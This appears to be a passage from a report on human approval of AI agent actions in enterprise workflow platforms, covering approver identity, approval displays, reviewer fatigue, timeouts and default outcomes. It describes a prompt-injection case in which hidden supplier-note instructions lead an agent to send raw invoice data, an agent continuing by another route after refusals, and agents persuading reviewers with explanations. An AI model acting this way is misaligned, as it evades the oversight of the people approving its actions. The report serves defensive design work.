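To prevent self-approval, the platform has to compare the approver with the requester, and it may identify the requester from the account the agent runs under. By default, a ServiceNow agent runs as a "dynamic user", with the identity and roles of the person who starts it. A company can instead give it an "AI user", its own account with fixed roles, according to ServiceNow. Workday (2026) offers a similar choice between "delegate mode", in which the agent acts on a user's behalf, and "ambient mode", in which it acts as itself.

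Suppose the accounts-payable agent creates the payment request under the clerk's identity. The clerk is then recorded as the creator, so a rule that bars creators from approving their own requests will block her. If the agent uses its own account, the agent is recorded as the creator, and the clerk can approve the payment because her name doesn't match the creator's.

The agent's identity also affects manager lookups. If an agent submits a refund under its own account through one of Salesforce's older approval processes, the default "submitter's manager" is whoever the administrator entered as that account's manager. That could be an agent owner who knows little about refunds, or the field could be empty.

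The purchasing system ShopUW+ records who created a requisition in a "Prepared By" field and who it was created for in a "Prepared For" field. Neither person can approve the requisition at any step, according to ShopUW+'s *UPDATED Pro Tip*. For the supplier payment, the agent's account would go in "Prepared By" and the clerk in "Prepared For". In ServiceNow, a developer can add a similar check with a script that runs when someone approves a request and blocks the approval if that person is in the "Requested for" field.

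The clerk's identity can be lost when one agent calls another. ServiceNow checks each component's access against the identity the previous component ran under. If the clerk starts a coordinating agent that runs as an AI user, ServiceNow checks the next agent against the AI user rather than the clerk. The workflow should therefore take the clerk's identity from her signed-in session and carry it as a separate value through to the payment request.

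When an invoice starts the agent automatically, ServiceNow runs the agent in a system session, so the company has to decide whom to exclude as approvers. For the supplier payment, it could reasonably exclude the employee who entered the invoice and the one who changed the bank account, because either could have caused the payment.

Under supervised execution, an agent's run-as identity can also affect whether anyone can answer an approval request. In the forum discussion *ServiceNow AI Agent Trigger Issue* (2025), a developer set an agent to run as the person who reported an incident, but could run it only autonomously. One reply suggested that the person who reported the incident probably lacked the roles needed to respond to a supervised tool.

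Giving the agent a separate account makes it easier to tell its actions from those of people. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends this, partly so that agents can't take on human users' permissions. ServiceNow's default makes the two easier to confuse. Dmytriiev, Shyshkova and Eggenschwiler told a telecommunications operator that ServiceNow logs an agent's actions under either the delegating user or the AI user, depending on the configuration. If the finance manager starts an agent that runs with her identity and has a tool for recording approvals, the agent might approve a payment in her name. A company can limit this risk with "role masking", which restricts the roles an agent can use when it runs as a dynamic user.

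An agent with its own account can still approve its own proposals if the account has broad permissions. The Salesforce forum thread *In multi-step approval process, why can one person approve all levels?* (2013) describes an employee who could approve requests that nobody had assigned to her. A reply said she might have the "Modify All" permission and quoted a Salesforce help article on why users can approve their own records. The thread is old, so a company should test current behaviour by signing in as a user with the agent's permissions and trying to approve a test refund that the agent submitted.

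## What the approver sees and how well people judge it

Even the right approver can make a bad decision if the request leaves out a fact she needs. The finance manager has the authority to stop the $18,400 supplier payment, but she will only do so if the request gives her a reason.

### What each platform puts in front of the approver

An approval request can contain text that the workflow's builder wrote in advance, data that the system copied from its records, and text that the model wrote during the run. The approver often can't tell which is which.

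In a manual stage in Copilot Studio, the approver sees the title and details the maker entered, plus any values from the flow that the maker has mapped to inputs. Microsoft's example has inputs for the expense's ID, its amount and the manager's approval details. If the maker of the supplier approval maps only the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, the finance manager won't see the destination account, even though the flow has it. She also can't see where a mapped value came from, so an amount the flow looked up in the accounting system looks the same as one the agent filled in.

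Microsoft explains how approvers can read an AI stage's decision and reasons in the history of a completed approval, but not whether they can see them in an open request. A maker who wants the manager to have this information while deciding would need to check. For the planned setting that pauses individual tool calls, Microsoft promises a request "describing what the agent intends to do", but doesn't say who or what writes the description.

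According to AWS, Amazon Bedrock's user confirmation sends the application a confirmation question from the agent, along with the function's name and parameters. The developer defined the function and parameter names, and the model generated the values. The application controls how much of this the approver sees, so it could show all five values of the `paySupplier` call or only the question.

ServiceNow's *Introducing agentic workflows* advises designers of supervised agents to list the planned steps and ask for permission in a separate chat bubble. For a plan with several steps, the recommended question is "Would you like to begin executing this plan?" According to the same guidance, users get no indication of which steps are automated and which are supervised, so a clerk who answers yes may expect another question before the payment when there won't be one. According to samyukthare's guide,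 users can view the agent's reasons and sources in supported workflows. In ServiceNow's description from November 2025, the sources accompany the final output, which may be too late for a decision mid-run. ServiceNow's instructions for supervised tools don't specify whether the reviewer sees the tool's parameters, so a company should check this with a test payment.

In a ServiceNow flow approval, the approver decides on a record and can see whichever fields the company displays. The same applies to the refund request in Salesforce. If the agent created that request, the model probably wrote the reason for the refund.

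| Request | The builder writes | The system supplies | The model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio, manual stage | Title and fixed details | Looked-up values mapped to inputs | Mapped values that the agent filled in |
| Bedrock, returned call | Names of the function and parameters, and the screen | Identifiers | Parameter values |
| ServiceNow, supervised tool | Progress messages | Status and links to sources | The proposed action |
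| ServiceNow flow approval or Salesforce record | Fields and layout | Values from lookups | Values that the agent entered |

### Two versions of the supplier request

Suppose the supplier is called Kessler Packaging and the agent writes the whole request:

> Invoice INV-7715 from Kessler Packaging is due this week. It matches its purchase order and the supplier's details are up to date, so the $18,400 payment is ready to send. Do you approve?

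Every factual statement in this message could be true. The supplier's details are up to date because somebody updated them on Tuesday.

A second version takes its facts from the pending call and the company's records:

| Item | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay Kessler Packaging, S-2093 | Pending call |
| Invoice and amount | INV-7715, $18,400 | Pending call |
| Payment date | 9 October 2026 | Pending call |
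| Destination account | NEW-4471 | Pending call |
| Account for the last 14 payments | OLD-2086 | Payment history |
| Change of bank details | 6 October, following an emailed request | Change log of the supplier's record |
| Phone call to the supplier about the change | No entry | Supplier's record |
| If you approve | $18,400 goes to NEW-4471 today, and the company may be unable to recover it | Maker's text |
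| If you reject | The invoice stays unpaid while the supplier-records team phones the supplier | Maker's text |

A fact helps the manager detect fraud only if it would probably look different for an honest payment. The invoice number, the amount and the match with the purchase order don't help, because an impostor who diverts a genuine invoice leaves all three correct. The destination account number isn't enough on its own either, because it doesn't show whether the account is new, and few managers remember a supplier's old number.

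The manager can see the error when the old account appears next to the new one. The date and source of the change are also suspicious, because an impostor would likewise email a request for a new account shortly before a large payment. This doesn't prove fraud, since honest suppliers also change banks, but the manager can see that nobody has phoned the supplier to confirm the change, and can do that next.

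The last two rows show her the downside of each answer, which is a reason to spend ten minutes on a phone call, but they don't reveal the error. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. Showing the manager whether she has already refused this payment would therefore also help.

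### Why the agent's own summary is weak evidence

When an agent makes a mistake, its summary usually presents the mistake as fact. If it misread $1,840 as $18,400, the summary will repeat the larger figure. In the Kessler case, the agent had no sign that the account was new, so it could not warn the manager. A fraudulent invoice that contains instructions for the agent could do more harm, because instructions that get the agent to propose a payment could also get it to write a reassuring summary. A language model can write a plausible justification for a bad payment about as easily as for a good one, so the justification gives the manager little evidence that the payment is good.

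Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an automated reviewer, a model that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. When the developers also showed the reviewer the agent's messages and the results of its tools, it did worse on a test set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The test set was small, and people may react differently from a model, but the result supports showing reviewers the action before any explanation of it.

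When the developers showed the reviewer only the tool calls, it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A finance manager also needs to know what the clerk asked for, so the approval request should quote the clerk's words, "pay everything due this week", rather than the agent's paraphrase.

The agent's summary can still help the manager follow a complicated case. It is safest below the facts, under a label such as "Written by the agent", with each claim linked to the record that would confirm it.

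### Storing the full context and showing the key facts

The second version of the request leaves out material such as the invoice, the purchase order, the clerk's conversation and the results of every lookup. This is part of the full context that AWS advises storing before notifying the reviewer. It is too large for the notification and may have to reach someone who isn't signed in to the agent's application.

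The reviewer should read the request in the same authenticated interface where she approves or rejects it. For example, a finance manager reviewing a bank account change would receive a short email, sign in, and find the change at the top of the page, with links to the documents. This keeps the bank details out of email and lets the approval application identify who opened them.

For reviewers without access to that interface, AWS suggests a short-lived link to the stored document. Anyone with the link can open the document until the link expires. A short lifetime limits this risk, but the link may expire before the reviewer opens it. A one-hour link sent on Thursday afternoon would have expired by 9:10 on Friday, and the manager might then approve from the email alone. The application could instead create a new link when she asks for one.

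AWS also tells developers to structure the context so that the key factors stand out and the reviewer doesn't have to search raw logs. The table in the Kessler request has a fixed order, with the new and old accounts in the fourth and fifth rows. A better page would move these rows to the top when the accounts differ and leave them out when they match. If every routine invoice came with nine rows of unremarkable facts, the manager would soon stop reading them.

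### How the display changes people's decisions

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the display matters. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the sending tool, and the file's name is harmless, so even the exact parameters don't reveal the problem. As with the supplier's account, the reviewer needs to know where a value came from.

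The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and showed each of them one of four displays. Each person decided on 12 proposed actions, half of them harmful.

| What participants saw | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same with exact parameters | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
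| The same with the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The fourth display had the same facts as the third, but added a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor, with links to the supporting steps. The estimated benefit was 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the change may have had no effect. With either display, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful actions that depended on a chain of several steps.

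Software can get the statement of consequences wrong too. In a separate test, the monitor behind the fourth display detected 107 of 120 violations, so reviewers would have had no correct warning about the other 13. Hossain and colleagues point out that a confident but incorrect statement could cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Their experiment used only correct statements, and they propose a study with deliberately wrong ones to find out how many reviewers would notice.

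Approval prompts in real use often resemble the weaker displays tested in the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents that work on files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One such command, `python3 setup.py`, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

### How often people catch a bad request

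Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier article. They reject 39% of plans.

Most of the prompts behind the 97% figure probably concern safe commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

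These results have limits. Anthropic used them to argue for its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they had no code of their own to lose, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful than the rest. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue.

The dangerous command was also rare, appearing once per session. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, half the actions were harmful, and people who saw only a short description refused 45% of them. Differences in the tasks and participants may explain part of the gap. But Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, in which people stop noticing a familiar prompt, to become the main danger when violations are rare.

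People outside software also approve actions they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day with 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 out-of-scope actions they saw (40.3%). Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some may have welcomed the phone call, so the approvals were not necessarily all oversights.

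Many users stop reading prompts altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports on file problems, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. According to The Decoder's report on another Anthropic study, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Growing trust may explain part of this rise, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can also come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

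All these figures come from interactive prompts, which interrupt someone in the middle of a task, so they don't measure how well an approver judges a stored request the next morning. The finance manager may do better, because she can choose when to read the request and has time to phone the supplier. She may also do worse, because she may not know what the agent was working on, as a developer would.

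A company can test its own approvers by mixing bad requests into the queue, with the payment step disconnected, and counting how many they refuse. Early estimates will be rough. If approvers refuse 12 of 20 bad requests, the observed rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

### A thousand requests with ten bad ones

Suppose a finance department receives 1,000 approval requests, of which 10 are bad. Its reviewers reject 60% of the bad requests and 2% of the good ones.

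| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Good requests | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| Total | 25.8 | 974.2 | 1,000 |

Four bad payments go out. Of the 25.8 rejections, 6 are correct, which is about 23%. The other 77% hold up legitimate payments.

These reviewers approve 97.4% of what they see, almost the same share as users of Claude Code. A 97% approval rate can therefore come from people who catch most bad requests or from people who click "approve" almost without looking. To know which kind of reviewers it has, a company needs to know how many of the bad requests they caught.

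Overall accuracy is just as misleading. The reviewers make the right decision in 97.6% of cases, but someone who approved everything would be right in 99%. A department that judged its managers by overall accuracy would therefore rate a manager who approved every request without reading it above these reviewers.

Everyday experience pushes reviewers in the same direction. A manager who handles 20 requests a day sees a bad one about once every five working days. When she rejects a payment, an annoyed colleague usually tells her it was fine, but weeks may pass before anyone discovers that she approved a fraudulent one. She learns from these experiences to approve faster, so a reviewer who starts at 60% may not stay at that level.

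### Sending fewer, riskier requests

AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals" and recommends using risk to decide which actions a person must review. The rule can combine fixed properties, such as the kind of action and the resource it affects, with information available at the time of the request, such as its timing, frequency and recent anomalies.

Suppose such a rule selects 100 of the 1,000 requests, including 8 of the 10 bad requests, and lets the other 900 run without review. The result depends on whether the reviewers become more careful.

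| | Bad requests rejected | Good requests rejected | Correct share of rejections | Bad requests that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of all 1,000 | 6 | 19.8 | 23% | 4 |
| Review of 100, with the same rejection rates | 4.8 | 1.8 | 72% | 5.2 |
| Review of 100, rejecting 90% of the bad and 5% of the good | 7.2 | 4.6 | 61% | 2.8 |

If the reviewers don't change, selection makes their work far less frustrating, since most of their rejections are now correct. But more bad payments go out, because two of them never reach a reviewer. The share of bad requests the company stops is the share the rule selects multiplied by the share of those that the reviewers reject. To beat the original 60% with a rule that selects 80% of bad requests, the reviewers have to reject more than 75% of the ones they see. If the rule selected fewer than 60%, even perfect reviewers couldn't match the original result.

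The reviewers have a good chance of improving if the company lets them spend the time they save on the remaining requests. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 requests take 8 hours and 20 minutes. Spread over 100 requests, the same time allows 5 minutes for each, enough to open the supplier's change log and start a phone call. If the department instead cuts the reviewing time by 90%, it should expect the results in the middle row of the table.

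Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that people review more carefully just because they get fewer requests. In one group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and sent the other 10, including all 7 extras, to the participants. They approved 46.1% of the extras, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. Another group set rules in advance and received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the extras they were asked about. That comparison is less exact because these participants saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about. The session took about 11 minutes, too short to show how fewer requests might affect someone who reviews them every week.

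The choice of rule matters as much as the number of requests. The invented company's $10,000 threshold would select the Kessler payment only because of its size, and it would also select every large electricity bill. It would miss an impostor who billed $9,000 twice. A rule that selects any payment to an account less than 30 days old would catch both the Kessler payment and the $9,000 bills, without selecting the electricity bills.

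Some requests don't need a person. AWS recommends that software reject clear policy violations so only ambiguous cases reach the queue. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar gate, which blocked an action when their monitor found a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. With one of two agents, harmful actions carried out fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. They suggest sending the undecided cases to a reviewer with a note of what evidence is missing. For the finance department, the gate could refuse any payment to an account that isn't in the supplier's record, and send the manager any payment to a recently changed account where nobody has logged a phone call.

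The company also needs to check the payments its rule lets through. Random sampling is unbiased but finds errors slowly. In the example, 2 of the 900 unreviewed payments are bad, so a 5% sample of 45 would contain 0.1 bad payments on average, and the company would have to sample about ten such batches to expect to find one. Suppliers who haven't received their money will probably report it sooner, and the company can use each report to learn which signal the rule lacked.

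## Timeouts and what happens when nobody answers

The finance manager may never answer the request to approve the $18,400 supplier payment, perhaps because she is ill or the email went to her spam folder. Several time limits apply at once, and the payment stays on hold until one of them passes.

### Four clocks

The company sets a timeout for the approval. The platform also limits how long the workflow run can last, and ends it at that point whether or not anyone has answered. The agent's session has a separate limit, often much shorter. Finally, the action itself only makes sense for a certain period. The Kessler invoice, for example, is due on Friday 9 October. If the bank accepts same-day payments until 3 p.m., an approval at 4 p.m. that day comes too late, even though the workflow could wait for weeks.

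The company should therefore work backwards from the action. A deadline of noon on Friday would leave three hours to find another approver.

The table below lists the platforms' limits. The AWS figures come from the AWS documentation pages *Agent*, *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* and *Step Functions service quotas*. In *Power Automate’s 30-Day Run Limit*, Jones (2026) checked the 30-day limit against Microsoft's documentation on 24 August 2026. The chat limit comes from ServiceNow's *Closing Virtual Agent and Agent Chat conversations*.

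| Clock | Platform | Limit | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Power Automate | 28 days | Microsoft, known issues, undated |
| Approval | Power Automate | 29.5 days | Microsoft, support article, undated |
| Approval | ServiceNow, "Ask for Approval" | None unless the maker sets a due date | ServiceNow, March 2026 |
| Approval | ServiceNow, supervised agent in a flow | None stated | ServiceNow, February 2026 |
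| Workflow run | Power Automate | 30 days | Jones, August 2026 |
| Workflow run | Step Functions, Standard type | 1 year | AWS, undated |
| Workflow run | Step Functions, Express type | 5 minutes | AWS, undated |
| Agent session | Bedrock Agents | 60 to 5,400 seconds idle, as the developer chooses | AWS, undated |
| Agent session | AgentCore Runtime | 15 minutes idle and 8 hours in total, by default | AWS, undated |
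| Agent session | ServiceNow chat | 2 hours idle, by default | ServiceNow, January 2025 |

Salesforce doesn't appear to publish a time limit for its approval requests.

Microsoft's timeout figures for Power Automate don't quite agree. Its support article describes approval flows that time out after 28 days, then gives 29.5 days as the enforced timeout and 30 days as the point where any running flow fails. It is safest for a company to plan for a decision within 28 days, the shortest of these limits.

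The 30 days begin when the run starts, not when the flow requests approval. If a flow spends ten days collecting documents before it sends the request, the manager has at most 20 days to answer. According to Jones, the 30 days don't restart when the flow reaches a later approval stage or starts another flow, called a child flow.

Step Functions allows a much longer wait. Serverless Land's sample describes the wait for a task token as indefinite, but AWS ends a Standard workflow after one year. An Express workflow can't wait for a task token, and a customer can't change a workflow's type after creating it, according to AWS's *Choosing workflow type in Step Functions*.

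A year is far too long to wait for most approvals. Cui (2024), in *How to handle execution timeouts in AWS Step Functions*, warns that a workflow without a sensible timeout can look stuck to its users. It is easy to forget to set one. 笠原 (2026), in the talk *Step FunctionsでAIエージェント × 人の承認を試す*, presents a workflow in which an agent drafts a reply to a customer and a person approves it by email. The approval step in the slides has no timeout, so if the reviewer overlooked the email, the customer could go without a reply for a year.

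A Bedrock Agents session expires after at most 90 minutes of waiting, which is too short for an overnight approval, and AWS deletes the conversation's data when the session expires. The workflow therefore has to store the pending action outside the session.

In AgentCore Runtime, a developer can raise the idle limit to eight hours but can't raise the total time limit above eight. Each new call to the session resets the idle timer, but not the total. When either limit passes, AWS shuts down the small virtual machine that runs the session. The application can resume the session on a new machine, but presumably loses anything the old one held only in memory. When Step Functions calls an agent in the AgentCore harness, the call can last at most 15 minutes, according to 笠原, which is another reason to put the approval in a separate step.

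ServiceNow checks for idle chats once an hour, so an idle chat with the default limit closes after two to three hours. ServiceNow doesn't specify whether closing the chat also cancels a supervised tool's unanswered question. Only the person supervising a run can answer the agent's questions in ServiceNow, so the work may stall if that person is away.

### Requests that outlive their workflow

In Power Automate, a flow that waits too long fails, but the approval request stays open. Suppose the manager receives the Kessler request on 8 October but is away until 9 November, 32 days later. The request is still in her list, so she clicks "Approve". Power Automate can record her decision, but the supplier doesn't get paid because the flow has already failed.

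Such a request is an orphaned approval, which Microsoft calls "abandoned". It misleads people because it looks like any other request. The manager believes she has released the payment. Meanwhile, the clerk may have asked the agent again, creating a second request for the same invoice, or a colleague who sees "Approved" may pay the supplier by hand.

Power Automate used to remove timed-out approvals from the approvals centre, and anyone who tried to approve one got an error message, according to a Microsoft rule quoted by SharePains (2018), a blog about Microsoft's automation tools. Timed-out approvals now stay open until someone deletes them. The failed run is also hard to investigate because Microsoft keeps run history for only about 30 days.

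A company can prevent most orphaned approvals by setting its own timeout, well below 28 days, on the action that waits. When that timeout passes, the run is still active and can close the request, mark the payment as expired and notify the clerk. If the run reaches its own limit, it can't do any of this. Jones recommends testing the timeout branch with a short value to avoid waiting 30 days to find out that it is empty. He also suggests a separate scheduled flow that looks for stuck records and alerts their owner.

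ServiceNow users have reported a similar problem. In *Time out using ASK for Approval Due date*, Gezahegn described a flow whose approval records still had the state "Requested" after the two-minute due date had passed. One reply said that the timeout controls only the flow's next step, so the maker has to add an action that updates the records. Another suggested that the due date might follow a work schedule that wasn't running, which would put the deadline far in the future. The thread doesn't settle the cause. A company can check its own flow by letting a test request expire and then trying to approve it.

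On AWS, the customer's approval application holds the request, so it has to close the request when Step Functions stops waiting. Otherwise the manager can press a button that no longer has any effect.

### Approvals that take longer than 30 days

Some approvals legitimately take months, such as a contract that needs a board's consent. For these, Microsoft recommends two flows instead of one long wait, according to Microsoft's *Create and test an approval workflow with Power Automate*. Applied to a payment, the pattern would work like this:

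1. The first flow saves the payment details in a record, sends the request with the "Create an approval (v2)" action, stores the approval's identifier in the record, and ends.
2. Dataverse keeps the open request. No flow is running.
3. When the approver answers, the new response starts the second flow.
4. The second flow uses the identifier to find the payment record, checks the answer and makes the payment if the approver said yes.

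Microsoft introduced this pattern in 2019, when Dataverse was still called Common Data Service. In *Long-lived approvals and flows on Common Data Service*, Microsoft also promised that flows using only that database's connector and built-in actions could run for up to one year. That page is now archived, and Jones describes the current 30-day limit without mentioning this exception.

The two-flow pattern removes the run limit, which was the only thing that would have stopped a forgotten request. An approval that arrives after eight months starts the second flow just as a next-day approval would. The payment record therefore needs a due date, and the second flow has to check it before paying. A scheduled flow can mark overdue records as expired. The requester can also cancel a request made with the "Create an approval (v2)" action.

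SharePoint Europe's *How to Overcome the Power Automate Approvals 30 days Limit* describes an alternative in which a flow waits for an existing approval and restarts whenever the wait times out. This works because the approval record expires much later than the run. However, the approver might answer between the end of one wait and the start of the next, a problem similar to the race between separate "create" and "wait" actions. The two-flow pattern avoids this problem because it has no wait action.

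### Choosing a default outcome

When the approval's deadline passes, the company can do one of five things with the pending action.

| Default outcome | Effect on the supplier payment | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The payment doesn't run, and the clerk can submit it again | The company pays a genuine supplier late |
| Approve | The payment runs | Money goes out although nobody has checked it |
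| Escalate | Someone else gets the request | That person may not answer either |
| Ask again | The manager gets another request | The requests may repeat without end |
| Fail | The run stops with an error | Nobody may know that the payment is missing |

Escalating the request or asking again only postpones the choice, so each needs a limit and a final outcome. Failing the run has the same immediate effect as refusing the request, but without an explanation. As Jones points out, a run that times out quietly leaves people unsure whether someone rejected the request, lost it or is still considering it. He recommends a visible "Expired" status that the process owner can use to restart the request.

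Vendors differ on what should happen when nobody answers. AWS recommends a safe fallback, typically blocking the operation. ServiceNow lets the person building the workflow choose whether a request is approved, rejected or cancelled automatically at its due date. One part of ServiceNow's documentation suggests rejecting requests after a set time. But in its example of a technician assigned to an urgent incident, the system approves the request if the manager doesn't answer within one business day, so that the repair isn't delayed.

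Both can be right, because the better default depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance that an unanswered action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action runs, and *B* the cost of withholding a good one. Approving by default costs *pL* on average, because a loss occurs only when the action is harmful. Refusing by default costs (1 − *p*)*B*, because it does damage only when the action was good. Default approval is therefore cheaper only if

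*pL* < (1 − *p*)*B*

Suppose 2% of the payment requests that nobody answers are harmful, each harmful payment loses the company $50,000, and withholding a good payment costs $200 in late fees and extra work. Approving an unanswered request then costs an average of 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, and refusing it costs an average of 0.98 × $200 = $196, so the company should refuse by default. Approval would be cheaper only if withholding a good payment cost more than about $1,020, or if fewer than about 0.4% of the payments were harmful.

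*p* has to be estimated for the requests that nobody answers, which may differ from the rest. If the manager was on holiday, the unanswered requests are probably typical. If she approves the easy requests and leaves the puzzling ones for later, the unanswered ones are riskier than average. Default approval can also raise *p*, because a fraudster who learns of it can time an invoice for when the manager is away instead of having to deceive her.

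When inaction causes the harm, refusing by default costs more than approving by default. Suppose a security monitoring agent detects a laptop encrypting files on a shared drive and proposes to disconnect it. One in ten of these alarms is false, and a needless disconnection costs $500 in lost work. Leaving an infected laptop connected costs $20,000. Approving by default therefore costs an average of 0.1 × $500 = $50 per alarm, while refusing costs 0.9 × $20,000 = $18,000. Since the damage grows during the wait, the timeout should be a few minutes at most. It may be better to disconnect the laptop immediately and ask a person whether to reconnect it.

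ServiceNow's incident example follows the same logic. A manager can reassign a badly chosen technician, while the outage continues as long as nobody works on it. But a maker could copy the setting into a flow where the consequences are different. In the payment flow, automatic approval at the due date would release the $18,400 to the new account. The flow's check for an "approved" state wouldn't prevent this, because an automatic approval presumably produces the same state as the manager's.

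### Reminders and escalation

Most late answers need only a reminder, not a default outcome. In Jones's example schedule for a purchase, a reminder goes out after two business days, the request escalates after four and it expires after seven. The Kessler payment needs the same sequence within one morning, perhaps with a reminder at 10 a.m. and escalation at noon.

In Power Automate, the flow's maker sets a timeout on the action that waits for the approval and adds a branch that runs only if that action times out. The maker writes the timeout in standard duration notation, where `PT2M` means two minutes. In an example on Microsoft Power Users, Microsoft's community site, a line manager has two days to approve an expense. If the manager doesn't answer in time, the flow asks both the line manager and a more senior manager, and the first answer counts.

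The first request remains when the flow escalates. Power Platform & Beyond, a blog on Microsoft's tools, advises deleting it from Dataverse, which requires a premium licence, before sending the new one. Otherwise, the line manager has two requests for the same expense, and only one still has any effect.

People building ServiceNow flows can chain two approvals so that an unanswered request goes to a second approver. vikasgc1999 asked on ServiceNow's forum in 2024 how to send reminders for seven days and then give the next-level manager five more days. A reply suggested setting a due date that cancels the first approval after seven days, then sending the request to the manager's manager if the state is "cancelled". A separate daily flow finds pending requests and sends the reminders.

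ServiceNow also sets the state to "cancelled" when a flow has an approval rule but no rejection rule, and the answers don't satisfy the approval rule. If the first manager refuses the supplier payment in such a flow, the flow might handle her refusal as a missing answer and ask her superior, who could approve the payment without knowing that she had refused it. Adding a rejection rule lets the flow distinguish a refusal from a missing answer.

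In Step Functions, the timeout should be on the approval step. `TimeoutSeconds` sets the limit, and a `Catch` clause sends the workflow to another step when the limit passes, such as one that notifies a second reviewer. If only the whole execution has a timeout, the workflow ends when the limit passes, and no later step can escalate the request. Companies that use Salesforce can buy an add-on to handle escalation. Conga's *Auto-Escalating Approval Requests* describes a background service that periodically checks for overdue requests and reassigns them to a new approver.

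Escalation is worthwhile only if the next approver judges well. In the payment example, refusing unanswered requests costs $196 on average. Suppose the second approver accepts every good payment but misses 40% of the harmful ones, as the reviewers in the earlier calculation did. Her decisions then cost 0.4 × $1,000 = $400 on average, about twice as much as refusing automatically. She would have to catch more than about 80% of the harmful payments to do better. Someone on the supplier-records team who can telephone Kessler may be more likely to manage that than a senior manager who answers from her phone between meetings.

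### How long requests wait for a busy reviewer

Requests can also expire because the reviewer has too many of them. A simple queue model gives a rough idea of the wait. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and one reviewer, who can decide *μ* requests an hour, handles them in order. Her review times are exponentially distributed, so many are short and a few are long. The mean time from a request's arrival to its decision is 1/(*μ* − *λ*) hours, and the share that takes longer than *t* hours is *e*^(−(*μ* − *λ*)*t*).

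With capacity for 15 requests an hour, or four minutes each, the results are:

| Requests an hour | Mean time to a decision | Share taking over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 14 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 15 or more | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

Increasing the load from 12 to 14 requests an hour triples the mean time to a decision. A one-hour timeout that affects few requests at 12 an hour would affect more than a third at 14. If the default outcome were approval, many actions would run without review on the busiest days, even though nobody had decided to relax the control.

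More careful reviewing has a similar effect. If the reviewer takes five minutes for each request instead of four, her capacity falls to 12 an hour, and the queue keeps growing at 12 arrivals an hour, a rate she could handle before. Adding a second reviewer who works from the same queue, with both taking four minutes a request, cuts the mean time at 14 requests an hour from an hour to about five minutes.

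In the model, the reviewer is always working. In reality, she might work from 9 to 5 on weekdays, 40 of the week's 168 hours, while the agents run continuously. She could then handle 600 requests a week, an average of about 3.6 for each hour of the week. If the agents sent 12 requests an hour, 2,016 would arrive each week and she would never catch up.

Even a manageable load causes long delays after a weekend. Suppose three requests arrive every hour, day and night, or 504 a week, and a reviewer can handle 15 an hour from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, or 600 a week. In the 64 hours between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, 192 requests accumulate. A request that arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday waits behind all of them until Tuesday afternoon. Because new requests keep arriving, the reviewer doesn't clear the queue until the end of Wednesday. Putting the requests with the earliest deadlines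 first would protect the urgent ones but make the rest wait longer.

A deadline can count working hours or all hours. ServiceNow's incident example counts one business day on a weekday schedule from 8 to 5, so a request made at 4 p.m. on Friday expires at 4 p.m. on Monday. With a plain duration of two days, as in the Power Automate expense example, a request made at that time would presumably expire on Sunday, before the line manager returned to work. Working hours are usually better for payments. The infected laptop would keep causing damage over the weekend, so the company needs either a reviewer on call or a default that disconnects the laptop.

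## Carrying out an action after a delayed approval

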